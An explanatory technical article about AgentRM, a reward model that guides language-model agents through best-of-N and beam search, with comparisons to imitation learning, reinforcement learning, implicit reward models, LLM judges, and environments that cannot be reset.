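# AgentRM: a reward model that guides language-model agents at test time

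## The first choice: train the agent or train a reward model

AgentRM is a method for improving language-model agents on unfamiliar tasks. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Tsinghua University, presented it in *AgentRM* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Developers who want a better agent usually train the agent itself on examples of the work. AgentRM leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second model, an 8-billion-parameter reward model also called AgentRM, to score the agent's attempts. A search program uses the scores to choose among the attempts while the agent works. The experiments used models from 2024, chiefly LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, so the results describe agents of that generation.

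### How a language-model agent works

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program sends part of that text to an environment as a command and adds the environment's reply to what the model reads next. Alfworld is one such environment, a house that exists only as text. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built it from an older visual simulator (*ALFWorld*, 2020). One of its tasks is to place a cooled lettuce on a countertop (*WALL-E 2.0*, 2025).

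The agent starts with the instruction and a list of the furniture in the room. It may write a short thought, such as that lettuce is usually in the kitchen, and then the command "go to countertop 1". The environment returns a list of what is there. If the list includes a lettuce, the agent writes "take lettuce 1 from countertop 1", goes to the fridge, writes "cool lettuce 1 with fridge 1", and carries the lettuce back. If a command contains a wrong object name, the environment returns only "Nothing happens", without indicating what was wrong.

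The policy model is the language model that chooses the commands. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at the task, including the instruction, the agent's thoughts and actions, and the environment's replies. The state at a given step is everything in the trajectory up to that step. The first state is s₁ = (u, o₀), where u is the instruction and o₀ is the opening observation. Each step adds an action aₜ and a reply oₜ, so sₜ₊₁ = (sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). Because the state is only a transcript, it can leave out much about the house, such as the contents of a drawer that the agent has not opened.

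The environment returns a number between 0 and 1, the outcome reward, only at the end of the attempt. Some environments reward only full success, while others return a progress rate, the share of the task the agent completed. Shridhar and colleagues illustrate partial credit with the task of putting a hot potato on the countertop. The task has three conditions: heat something, put a potato on the countertop, and do both with the same potato. An agent that puts down a cold potato has met one of the three conditions.

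The agent gets no feedback on whether it is on a good path until the attempt ends. A reward model provides an estimate by scoring how good a partial or complete trajectory is. The most successful version in AgentRM predicts the value of a state, which is the final reward expected if the agent continues from there. It is trained on attempts whose outcomes the environment has already scored.

### The nine test environments

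Xia and colleagues trained AgentRM in three environments and tested it in nine. An environment is held-in for a model if it supplied some of that model's training data, and held-out otherwise. For example, Alfworld is held-in for AgentRM but held-out for a policy model trained only on Webshop.

| Environment | Type of task | Test tasks | Reward model trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop | Web navigation: shopping on a simulated site | 200 | Yes |
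| Alfworld | Household tasks in text | 134 | Yes |
| Sciworld | Simulated science experiments | 90 | Yes |
| BabyAI | Movement and objects in a grid world | 112 | No |
| Jericho | Text game | 20 | No |
| PDDL | Text game | 60 | No |
| Maze | Text game | 25 | No |
| ToolQuery | Look-ups with weather, film and academic tools | 60 | No |
| ToolOperation | Changes to to-do lists and spreadsheets | 40 | No |

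The three held-in environments contain 424 of the 741 test tasks. Xia and colleagues weight their overall score by the number of tasks, so Webshop counts ten times as much as Jericho. In Maze, where the agent either succeeds or fails, one task moves its score by four points. For two of the held-in environments, Alfworld and Sciworld, the reward model's training data and the nine-environment test come from different benchmarks.

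### What training on one environment does to the others

Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. The experiment that motivates AgentRM compares fine-tuning a policy model with fine-tuning a reward model. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a policy model separately on Webshop, Alfworld and Sciworld, and each time measured the change in score on all three. They then did the same with a reward model, which chose the best of five attempts by the policy (best-of-5). Each cell below gives the change in points for the fine-tuned policy model, then for the fine-tuned reward model.

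| Trained on | Tested on Webshop | Tested on Alfworld | Tested on Sciworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webshop | +3.57 / +9.04 | −34.32 / +5.73 | −44.44 / +16.34 |
| Alfworld | −8.41 / −2.14 | +36.53 / +6.98 | −33.18 / −0.11 |
| Sciworld | −42.73 / +0.04 | −35.07 / +4.81 | +20.87 / +14.43 |

The fine-tuned policy model got worse in all six cases outside its training environment, by 33 points on average. The reward model improved results in four of those cases, though one gain was a negligible 0.04 points, and lowered them slightly in the other two, for an average gain of 4.1 points. In the training environment itself, the policy model gained more, averaging 20 points compared with the reward model's 10.

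Small changes such as −2 or +5 could be chance, because the standard error of an agent's score is about four points when it succeeds on about half of 134 yes-or-no tasks. The falls of 33 points or more are too large to be chance. The reward model from Webshop helped more on Sciworld than the one from Sciworld did, which suggests that some of what a reward model learns is not specific to its environment. Both losses came with the reward model from Alfworld. Xia and colleagues also found this model comparatively weak across the nine environments. They suggest that this may be because its training data recorded only success or failure, which carries less information than a progress rate.

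Best-of-5 also takes more computation, since it needs five attempts and five scorings for every task, while a fine-tuned policy model needs only one attempt. The figure's caption describes both halves of the experiment as best-of-5 with a reward model, but the main text describes the policy half as fine-tuning, so it is unclear how many attempts the policy scores are based on.

The difference could also come from the amount of training data. The imitation data in the main experiments comprised 1,938 expert trajectories for Webshop, 830 for Alfworld and 370 for Sciworld, far fewer than the states available to the reward model. Xia and colleagues therefore matched the amounts in two ways, by cutting the reward model's set to about 4,000 states and by enlarging the policy model's set to about 48,000 examples with successful trajectories from their search data. The reward model scored higher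 at both sizes. If anything, this matching favours the policy model, since a whole trajectory trains it on every action while a state gives the reward model a single number to learn. However, the matching does not equalise the work done at test time.

Training the reward model on 4,000 states gave an overall score of 57.6 on the nine environments, compared with 52.7 for greedy search. In greedy search, the policy model makes a single attempt and always takes its most probable output. The score then grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of states, up to 353,000, without levelling off. If the paper's final best-of-5 score of 61.5 came from the largest set, the first 4,000 states produced more than half of the total gain, and each later doubling of the data added about 0.6 points.

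### Why choosing among attempts does less damage

Xia and colleagues hypothesize that the contrast comes from what each model has to learn. Fine-tuning a policy model makes the action tokens in its training data more probable and suppresses others, including actions that would be right in a different environment. A reward model learns by regression to predict a number for how well a task is going, and this prediction should depend less on the exact wording of the commands. The experiment's results are consistent with this hypothesis.

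Another, simpler explanation may be that a reward model picking one of five attempts returns only what the unchanged policy model has already produced. The policy keeps all its general ability, and selection can change its behaviour only to a limited extent.

Probability theory puts a number on "so far". Rank all the trajectories the policy might produce by their reward-model score, and let x be the share of its attempts that score no higher than a given one. For one random attempt, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of N attempts its density is N·xᴺ⁻¹. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability, taken over outputs of the new distribution. Here it is the integral of N·xᴺ⁻¹ · log(N·xᴺ⁻¹) from 0 to 1, which comes to

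log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 5 this is 1.61 − 0.80, or about 0.81 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which earlier papers had quoted as the exact divergence, is an upper bound. It is close to the true value when each individual output is improbable, and too high when the same output appears repeatedly among the N samples. The bound holds for every prompt separately, so it applies to unfamiliar tasks as well as familiar ones, whatever the reward model has learned. Their formula for the new distribution also implies that no trajectory can become more than N times as probable as before, and that one the policy never produces stays at zero probability. Supervised fine-tuning has no comparable guarantee.

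A small divergence does not guarantee a good result, however, because the bound limits how far behaviour moves but not in which direction. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-5 returns the good output 31 times in 32 if the reward model ranks them correctly, and once in 32 if it ranks them the wrong way round. The divergence is about 0.55 nats in both cases.

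Selection would therefore cause a collapse like that of the fine-tuned policies only if the reward model systematically scored failed attempts above successful ones. If its scores are merely uninformative in a new environment, it picks more or less at random, and a random pick is on average as good as any one of the five attempts. This is enough to explain why the reward-model half of the experiment contains no large losses. It cannot explain gains such as +16.34 on Sciworld after training on Webshop, which require the reward model to have learned something that transfers. Xia and colleagues describe no control that picks at random among the same five attempts, which would show how much of each change comes from the reward model's scores.

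Research on forgetting gives the simpler explanation some independent support. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned many models on new tasks and found that the best predictor of lost abilities was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and the original model, measured on the new task. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in experiments with language models. They averaged over the original model's outputs, whereas the best-of-N bound averages over the new ones, but the divergence in that other direction still explained 93 per cent of the variation in the image experiment. Changes in the model's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

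*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link. Across its models, methods and data sets, the correlation between divergence and lost performance was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Distance from the original model probably helps explain why imitation did so much harm in the AgentRM experiment, but we don't know how much of the harm it accounts for.

### Reinforcement learning as the missing comparison

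The AgentRM paper fine-tuned the policy by supervised imitation. An expert agent solved the tasks, and training raised the probability of the expert's actions. In reinforcement learning, the policy model instead makes its own attempts, and training raises the probability of those that earned a high reward. Xia and colleagues call reinforcement learning for the policy "a natural extension" and leave it to future work. The omission matters because the two kinds of training cause very different amounts of forgetting.

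Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. Reinforcement learning hardly changed its scores on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised training reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. The difference depended mainly on where the training examples came from. When the model sampled its own answers and imitated only the correct ones, it behaved much as it did after full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from good and bad answers by others gave results similar to ordinary supervised training. Imitating expert trajectories is therefore close to the worst case for forgetting. The enlarged policy data set in the AgentRM comparison did contain successful attempts from the agent's own search, but that agent had already been through a round of expert imitation,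 and the attempts were collected before training rather than during it.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran the experiment that AgentRM lacks, although with different models and some different environments. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in five: Webshop, Alfworld, BabyAI, a question-answering environment with a search engine (SearchQA) and a crafting game (TextCraft). The smaller model gained an average of 51 points in the training environment and 3.32 in the other four, while the larger gained 41 and 3.44. Across the 40 combinations of model, training environment and unfamiliar test environment, scores rose in 28 and fell in 12.

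Those averages on unfamiliar environments are close to the +4.1 that the AgentRM reward models achieved, and the trained agents needed only one attempt per task. Webshop and Alfworld appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison of the change in points:

| What was trained | Trained on Webshop, tested on Alfworld | Trained on Alfworld, tested on Webshop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, by imitation (LLaMA-3-8B) | −34.32 | −8.41 |
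| Policy, by reinforcement learning (Qwen2.5-3B) | +9.87 | +6.56 |
| Policy, by reinforcement learning (Qwen2.5-7B) | −2.43 | +5.72 |
| Reward model, with best-of-5 (LLaMA-3-8B) | +5.73 | −2.14 |

The comparison is rough because the scoring and test sets differ, and because the Qwen models started at 13 and 27 points on Alfworld, too low to fall by 34. Even so, none of the reinforcement learning rows shows anything like the large drop under imitation, so the AgentRM experiment is better read as a case against imitating experts in a single environment than against training the policy at all.

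Reinforcement learning in one environment can also lower an agent's score in another. After training on BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on Webshop. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's dependence on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. By contrast, training on SearchQA raised the same model's Webshop score by 18 points, since both environments reward precise search queries. Transfer to Alfworld was difficult from most training environments, which Xi and colleagues attribute to Alfworld's sparse rewards and uninformative "Nothing happens" feedback. Their results cover one family of models and one training algorithm, with default settings.

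They also trained the larger model on two environments in succession, in all 20 possible orders. When the model learned Webshop and then TextCraft, its Webshop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32, and it scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly more than after training on TextCraft alone. The largest drop in an earlier environment was nine points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

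## Building the three kinds of reward model

An agent's environment scores an attempt only at the end, so Xia and colleagues compared three ways to score the steps along the way. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output that predicts the value of a state as a number. It learns from values estimated by a tree search. An implicit reward model learns from final outcomes alone, and it scores an action by how much more probable the action is under the trained model than under a reference model. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to pick the best of several trajectories, with no further training. The explicit model takes the most work to build, and the judge takes the least.

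### The explicit model: labelling states by tree search

The training data for the explicit model comes from an agent exploring the three held-in environments. The agent has to succeed fairly often, or nearly all the rewards it collects will be zero. Xia and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to imitate experts, using a quarter of the expert trajectories for Alfworld and Sciworld and, by the paper's counts, about a fifth for Webshop. The loss is −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), summed over the expert's thoughts and actions. The resulting agent needed much less compute to run than a 70-billion-parameter model and came within two points of it on Webshop and Alfworld, but was 10 points behind on Sciworld. Imitation harms performance in other environments, but that matters little here because this agent only collects data where it was trained. A developer whose agent already does reasonably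 well can skip the fine-tuning.

For each of the remaining 12,092 instructions, a program builds a search tree. Each node is a state, with a count N of visits and an estimate V of its value, and each branch is an action. The program repeats four stages 40 times:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program moves to the child with the highest V + c·√(log N(parent) / (1 + N(child))), and continues until it reaches a state it has not yet expanded.
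2. Expansion. The agent samples five actions in that state. The program merges identical ones and runs the rest, which gives up to five new states.
3. Simulation. From each new state the agent finishes the task once, always taking its most probable output. The outcome reward becomes the new state's first value. The program keeps the states along the way for later expansions.
4. Backpropagation. The program averages the new values into the estimate for every state on the path back to the root.

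The square root in the selection rule is a bonus for states that the search has rarely visited, and the constant c = 0.5 scales it. Suppose the parent has 7 visits. A child with a value of 0.5 and 1 visit scores 0.5 + 0.5·√(1.95/2) = 0.99, while a child with a value of 0.6 and 3 visits scores 0.6 + 0.5·√(1.95/4) = 0.95. The search picks the first child despite its lower value, because a single visit gives little evidence of how good that state is.

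Backpropagation updates a state's value as a running average. If a state has a value of 0.4 after 4 visits and its three new children have values of 1, 0 and 0.5, its new value is (0.4 × 4 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / (4 + 3) ≈ 0.44, and its visit count becomes 7.

A value estimated from one simulation is noisy, and in Alfworld it can only be 0 or 1, so the program discards states with fewer than 3 visits. A state gains visits mainly when the search expands it or one of its descendants, so the filter probably removes most of the tree's outermost states. The size of the training set is consistent with this, since 353,000 states from 12,092 trees is about 29 per tree, and 40 rounds can expand at most 40 states. The paper does not specify how the search counts repeat visits to a finished attempt, which it cannot expand. Anyone rebuilding the method would need to check this in the released code, because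 best-of-N scores finished attempts.

The last stage trains the reward model by regression. The model is again LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, with an added output layer (a value head) that turns its internal representation of a state into one number, V̂. Training minimises the average of (V̂ − V)² over the stored states. For the state above, whose value V is 0.44, a prediction of 0.6 gives a squared error of 0.026.

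These values differ slightly from the final reward the agent would earn if it simply carried on, because selection returns more often to promising branches and pulls the averages up towards the better actions. The values also describe the fine-tuned agent, while most of the later experiments use the reward model to guide the original agent. The scores are therefore safer to read as a ranking of states than as a forecast.

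### The implicit model: learning from outcomes alone

For the implicit model, Xia and colleagues sampled 16 complete trajectories per instruction and recorded only the outcome reward of each. The score of an action is

r = β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)),

where π is the probability of the action under the model in training, π_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β is 0.05. If training raises an action's probability from 0.02 to 0.10, its score is 0.05 × log 5, or about 0.08. The scores of the steps add up to the score of the whole attempt, and training moves this total towards the outcome reward. Nobody has to label a step, because the division of credit among the steps comes out of the training itself.

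The method comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), in which Yuan, Li and colleagues proved that a model trained in this way on outcomes also learns values for the steps. They used a loss for answers that are either right or wrong. Xia and colleagues replaced it with squared error so that the model could also learn from progress rates.

This change limits the average score of successful attempts, because probabilities sum to 1. For a whole attempt, exp(r/β) is the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and this ratio always averages 1 over the reference model's own attempts. If the reference model succeeds at a task one time in ten, its successful attempts can become at most ten times as probable on average. Their scores can therefore average no more than 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12, although the training target for a success is 1. The model may get closer to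 the target on the 16 sampled attempts, but not on the task as a whole, so the squared error keeps pushing towards a target that no model of this kind can reach. The compressed scale does no direct harm to best-of-N, which needs only the order of the scores.

### The LLM judge: choosing without training

The judge in the main comparison is LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with no training on agent tasks. Its prompt contains the task description, the goal and five trajectories numbered 1 to 5, and the model must return the number of the trajectory that is best and closest to solving the task. Xia and colleagues did not have it score each trajectory because several might tie for the top score. The drawback is that all five trajectories have to fit into one prompt.

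### What the explicit model reads and where it trains

By default, the explicit model reads the thoughts, the actions and the environment's replies, except the reply to the latest action. Xia and colleagues varied this input and measured the best-of-5 score:

| Input | Overall, nine environments | Sciworld | Jericho | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 61.5 | 50.1 | 30.0 | 80.0 |
| With the latest reply | 62.0 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 80.0 |
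| Without replies | 61.2 | 43.4 | 23.4 | 88.0 |
| Without thoughts | 61.1 | 48.7 | 32.1 | 84.0 |
| Without replies or thoughts | 58.3 | 45.7 | 22.1 | 44.0 |

Leaving out either thoughts or replies lowers the overall score by less than half a point, probably because each repeats much of what the other contains. Leaving out both lowers it by 3.2 points. Xia and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the actions, and that reading only these would save computation without much loss. This understates the loss, since 3.2 points is more than a third of the model's 8.8-point gain over greedy search. The effects also vary between environments. Without replies, the score on Sciworld falls by almost seven points, but gains on Webshop and Maze offset much of this in the overall score. Maze, with only 25 tasks, accounts for over a third of the overall drop when both are left out.

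The other design choice is how many environments to train on. The general model, trained on all three held-in environments, did better on most of the nine environments than models trained on just one. Xia and colleagues take this as evidence that varied tasks help. However, the general model also had more states to train on than any single-environment model, and more data alone improves the score. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with equal amounts of data. The researchers list having only three training environments as a limitation, attribute it to the manual work of setting up more, and expect that adding environments would help.

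### Comparing the types directly

To test the scores themselves, Xia and colleagues took pairs of states whose progress rates differed by more than 0.3 and checked how often each model gave the higher score to the state with more progress. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Held-out environment | LLM judge, % correct | Explicit model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 65.7 | 77.0 |
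| Jericho | 46.0 | 64.9 |
| PDDL | 70.7 | 65.4 |
| Maze | 65.8 | 94.7 |
| ToolQuery | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| ToolOperation | 42.1 | 57.9 |

The explicit model was more accurate than the judge in four of the six environments and averaged 72 per cent, against the judge's 62. It scored each state separately, whereas the judge was given both together. The paper does not give the number of pairs, but the figures for ToolOperation match 8 and 11 correct answers out of 19, so the samples may be very small. Progress so far is also an imperfect measure of value, because a state can show little progress and still be on the right path. On PDDL, the judge did better than the explicit model on pairs but worse at choosing among five complete attempts, where it scored 22.9 to the explicit model's 33.3.

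This test did not include the implicit model. In the nine environments, it scored 54.7 overall, almost seven points below the explicit model. That gap does not show that implicit models are worse in general, because the two models were trained differently. The explicit model learned from partial attempts with values averaged over several simulations, while the implicit one learned from complete attempts with a single outcome each. The implicit model also had a learning rate 20 times lower and made one pass through its data instead of two.

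In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed these differences by training both types on the same pairs of better and worse answers, with the same loss and the same six starting models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that each type ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
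|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit models did better after training on chat, and both types did about equally badly after training on mathematics. In a simpler experiment, the models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. Both types ranked the original answers perfectly, but on paraphrases the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2 per cent, while the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

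Razin and colleagues traced the difference to what one training step does to the score of an unseen answer. If the model's internal representations stay fixed, the score of an explicit model changes by

Δr = η·g·⟨h, h⁺ − h⁻⟩,

where η is the learning rate, g is a positive number, and h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the unseen answer, the better training answer and the worse one. The score rises if the unseen answer resembles the better answer more than the worse one, whatever words it uses. The formula for an implicit model has additional factors that depend on whether the exact tokens match, and these can be negative. Training can then lower the score of an answer that means the same as the better one in different words.

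An implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. Razin and colleagues showed this on the task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Their implicit models recognised correct routes 99.3 per cent of the time but could not produce a single one. This is evidence against a common alternative explanation, that an implicit model has the harder job because it must learn to do both.

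These experiments used complete answers, not the steps of an agent. They support AgentRM's idea that a regression model depends less on the wording of commands, but only for explicit models. They do not show which type should do better in an unfamiliar environment, where both the commands and the subject are new. A more recent paper, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), gives a reason to keep considering the implicit approach. It scores an agent's steps by comparing a policy model trained by reinforcement learning with its reference model, so nobody has to train a reward model. In its experiments, choosing among attempts with these scores worked better than using reward models trained for the specific task, and the scores predicted success better than a strong proprietary LLM judge.

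### Stronger judges and longer trajectories

Judges have improved much since LLaMA-3-8B. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges and reward models on 1,171 pairs of tool-using trajectories, where guessing would again score 50. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters scored 50.7, but Qwen3-4B, a newer model half its size, scored 67.4. The judge in the AgentRM paper was therefore weak more because it was an older model than because it was small. The best judge, Qwen-Plus, scored 70.0, only slightly higher than reward models with 70 billion parameters (69.2) and 7 billion parameters (67.0).

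Judges and reward models have different strengths, which the averages hide. GPT-5 was right on 84.8 per cent of the pairs about refusing unsafe requests, while the best reward model reached 62.4. On recovery from errors, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highest of all, at 75.4. Wang and colleagues also had several evaluators choose among four attempts by one agent. A random choice scored 49.3, the same reward model 52.1, Qwen-Plus 55.1 and a perfect choice 61.5. Panels of language models labelled most of the pairs, which may favour judges, but a separate benchmark's own evaluator scored the chosen attempts. Unlike AgentRM, the reward models were general ones that had not been trained on agent trajectories.

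*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what such training adds. People labelled 8,509 agent steps from 1,000 trajectories as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 prompted language models tried to reproduce the labels. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct matched 52.3 per cent of them, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched 81.6 per cent. Training a model on 800 of the trajectories raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent. Those 200 came from the same four sources as the training trajectories, and possibly from the same tasks, so the gain may not carry over to a new environment.

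*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of long written answers, gives reason for caution on this point. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to look up evidence before choosing between two answers. On pairs built the same way as its training data, the model was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools. On two general benchmarks it averaged 78.5, level with another trained model of the same size. None of these three studies takes a strong judge and a reward model trained on agent trajectories and compares them in an environment new to both.

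Long trajectories are hard for both types of evaluator, but the evidence on which handles them better is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that judges lost accuracy most steeply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, where several fell below chance, while the reward models declined more gradually. A judge has to read both trajectories together, which doubles its input. On pairs with more than 30 turns, however, the judges did better, at 65.8 per cent against 52.0 for the reward models. Both results can hold because a trajectory with many short turns may not contain many tokens. The longest single trajectory in the benchmark has under 30,000 tokens, so the drop beyond 32,000 is probably based on few pairs.

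In *AGENTHORIZON*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on even longer tasks, using recordings of people using computers with a median of 121 steps. They created failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task. They did not test any trained reward models. On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 80.9 per cent across successes and failures when it could search the recording with tools, and 68.6 per cent when it received the recording directly. Qwen 3.6 27B did better without tools, averaging 77.6 per cent compared with 70.4 per cent with them.

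Judges with similar averages made different mistakes. GPT-5.5 with tools accepted 71.8 per cent of the successful recordings and rejected 90.0 per cent of the failures. Qwen without tools accepted 93.8 per cent of the successes but rejected only 61.5 per cent of the failures. A developer choosing among several attempts has more reason to worry about accepted failures, because one of them may become the agent's answer.

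## Searching with the reward model

A reward model affects an agent only through the search program that uses its scores. Xia and colleagues tried best-of-N, which compares complete attempts, and beam search, which compares candidate actions at every step.

### The two procedures and their costs

Best-of-5 works as follows:

1. The policy model attempts the task five times from the same starting point. It samples its actions, so the attempts differ.
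2. The reward model scores each finished attempt.
3. The program returns the attempt with the highest score.

Beam search keeps up to five states at a time:

1. The policy model samples five candidate actions in each state, which gives up to 25 candidates.
2. The reward model scores all of them.
3. The program continues from the five best and drops the rest. Several of the five may come from the same earlier state.
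4. The program repeats this until the attempts end, then returns the finished attempt with the highest score.

The costs for a ten-step task are:

| Method | Actions the policy model generates | Scorings | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Best-of-5 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Beam search, executing candidates before scoring | about 250 | about 250 | about 250 |
| Beam search, scoring candidates before executing | about 250 | about 250 | about 50 |

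Beam search samples 25 actions at each of ten steps, for a total of 250. The total falls to 230 if the program samples only five actions at the first step, where there is just one state.

The last row is inferred from the reward model's input, and Xia and colleagues did not test it separately. Since the default model can score the latest action without the environment's response to it, a program could score 25 proposed actions and execute only the five it keeps. Each score estimates the final reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues as usual, which is known in reinforcement learning as the action value, Q(s, a).

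Beam search takes about five times as much computation as best-of-5, but it can be worthwhile on long tasks. Suppose that only one action is right at each of ten steps and that the policy model picks it half the time. A complete attempt then succeeds once in 1,024 tries, and best-of-5 has a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a success. At each step of beam search, five samples include the right action 97 per cent of the time. If the reward model always keeps it, the search completes all ten steps 73 per cent of the time. Real tasks usually allow more than one route, which narrows the difference.

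*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this advantage. To guarantee a good result, best-of-N can need a number of samples that grows exponentially with length, while a version of beam search that filters out improbable candidates needs only polynomial growth. The paper also proves that ordinary beam search can drop the right path early and cannot recover it later. The analysis covers text generation where each step is scored by the text's own probability, so it does not directly predict how an agent with a trained reward model will perform.

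### Environments that cannot be reset

Both searches need an environment that a program can copy or reset, which rules out many practical uses. Xia and colleagues do not list this condition among their method's limitations. Best-of-5 has to start five attempts from the same situation, and beam search has to continue from several situations at once. This is easy in the nine test environments because they are simulations. The tree search that produces the training data also needs such an environment, but a developer can run it in a simulator before deploying the agent.

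In a real online shop, best-of-5 could place five orders. The reward model would pick the best attempt, but the other four orders would still stand. Similarly, an agent that writes to a customer could send five messages. Attempts can also interfere with each other. If the first attempt deletes a file that the task needs, the other four start with a harder task, and comparing scores is no longer a reliable way to find the best approach. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that most search methods for language models assume that actions can be undone, and gives emails, financial trades and doses of medication as exceptions.

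A program can always cut the agent's transcript back to an earlier point, but it can only partly restore the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) uses this distinction to classify actions. Reading a file or querying a database changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Some other actions can be reversed exactly, and some have no practical remedy. A developer could use the same classes to decide where to search, letting the agent explore freely with harmless actions but commit to an irreversible one only once.

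Copying a real computer is possible but slow. *TClone* (2026) timed an agent that operates a desktop and found that, with standard tools for copying virtual machines and programs that are running, copying took so long that the language models accounted for less than half of the total time. As *BunshinRL* (2026) points out, copying only the files misses running programs and their memory. Replaying the agent's earlier actions can give a different result because of timing or the responses of remote services. A local copy also cannot undo the agent's effects on outside services.

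Web agents often return to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying their actions. *WebOperator* (2025) makes this safer by replaying them in a second browser tab and switching to it only if every page matches a stored snapshot. This catches failed replays, but it cannot cancel an order the agent has already placed.

### Choosing an action before executing it

When a program cannot copy the environment, it can sample several actions at each step and execute only the best one. This avoids the duplicate orders, but a bad choice still takes effect. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) addressed this problem for agents that edit and test code, where a search cannot save a state and return to it.

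A recent test of the approach comes from Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*. At each step a policy model proposed several actions, and a second language model, with no special training, picked one. For a ten-step task with five proposals per step, this means generating 50 actions but executing only 10, in a single environment. The researchers also proved a condition under which the selection cannot lower the expected reward:

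E[Q(s, a) − V(s)] ≥ 0,

where V(s) is the value of a state under the unaided policy, and the average runs over the states and actions of the guided agent. The selector can make some bad choices as long as its choices are, on average, at least as good as what the policy would have done alone.

The experiment used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works in a computer's command line. The success rates below are averages over two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

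| Policy model | One proposal per step | Four proposals | Eight proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 |

The agents also needed about 40 per cent fewer steps with four proposals and about half as many with eight. The selectors tended to choose actions that edited files or ran tests over those that only inspected something. Although the attempts were shorter, the models generated 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total.

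Both selectors were stronger than the policies they guided. Kimi-K3 solves about 88 per cent of these tasks by itself, although with different agent software. A developer who can afford to call it at every step would therefore probably get better results by using it as the agent. The experiment shows that choosing before execution can work with a good selector, but it does not show whether a small reward model such as AgentRM would be good enough. *Mid-Harness* (2026) studies a cheaper arrangement for similar tasks, in which the policy model checks its own proposals.

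In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a selector for agents that call software tools. For each proposed call, the selector estimates the probability of final success and its confidence in that estimate. The program then executes the call with the highest product of the two. The training pairs came from logged attempts, a simulated network of tools, and comparisons by a language model, so nobody had to try the rejected calls on real tools. The method raised task success on three benchmarks.

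A preliminary study suggests why it matters to judge an action early. Going back one step still left 95 per cent of failed attempts beyond recovery, and going back four steps left 76 per cent. Some of these tasks may have been too hard for the agent from the start, but undoing the last action was rarely enough. At 49 per cent of the decision points examined, the agent ranked a tool above an alternative that had a higher success rate.

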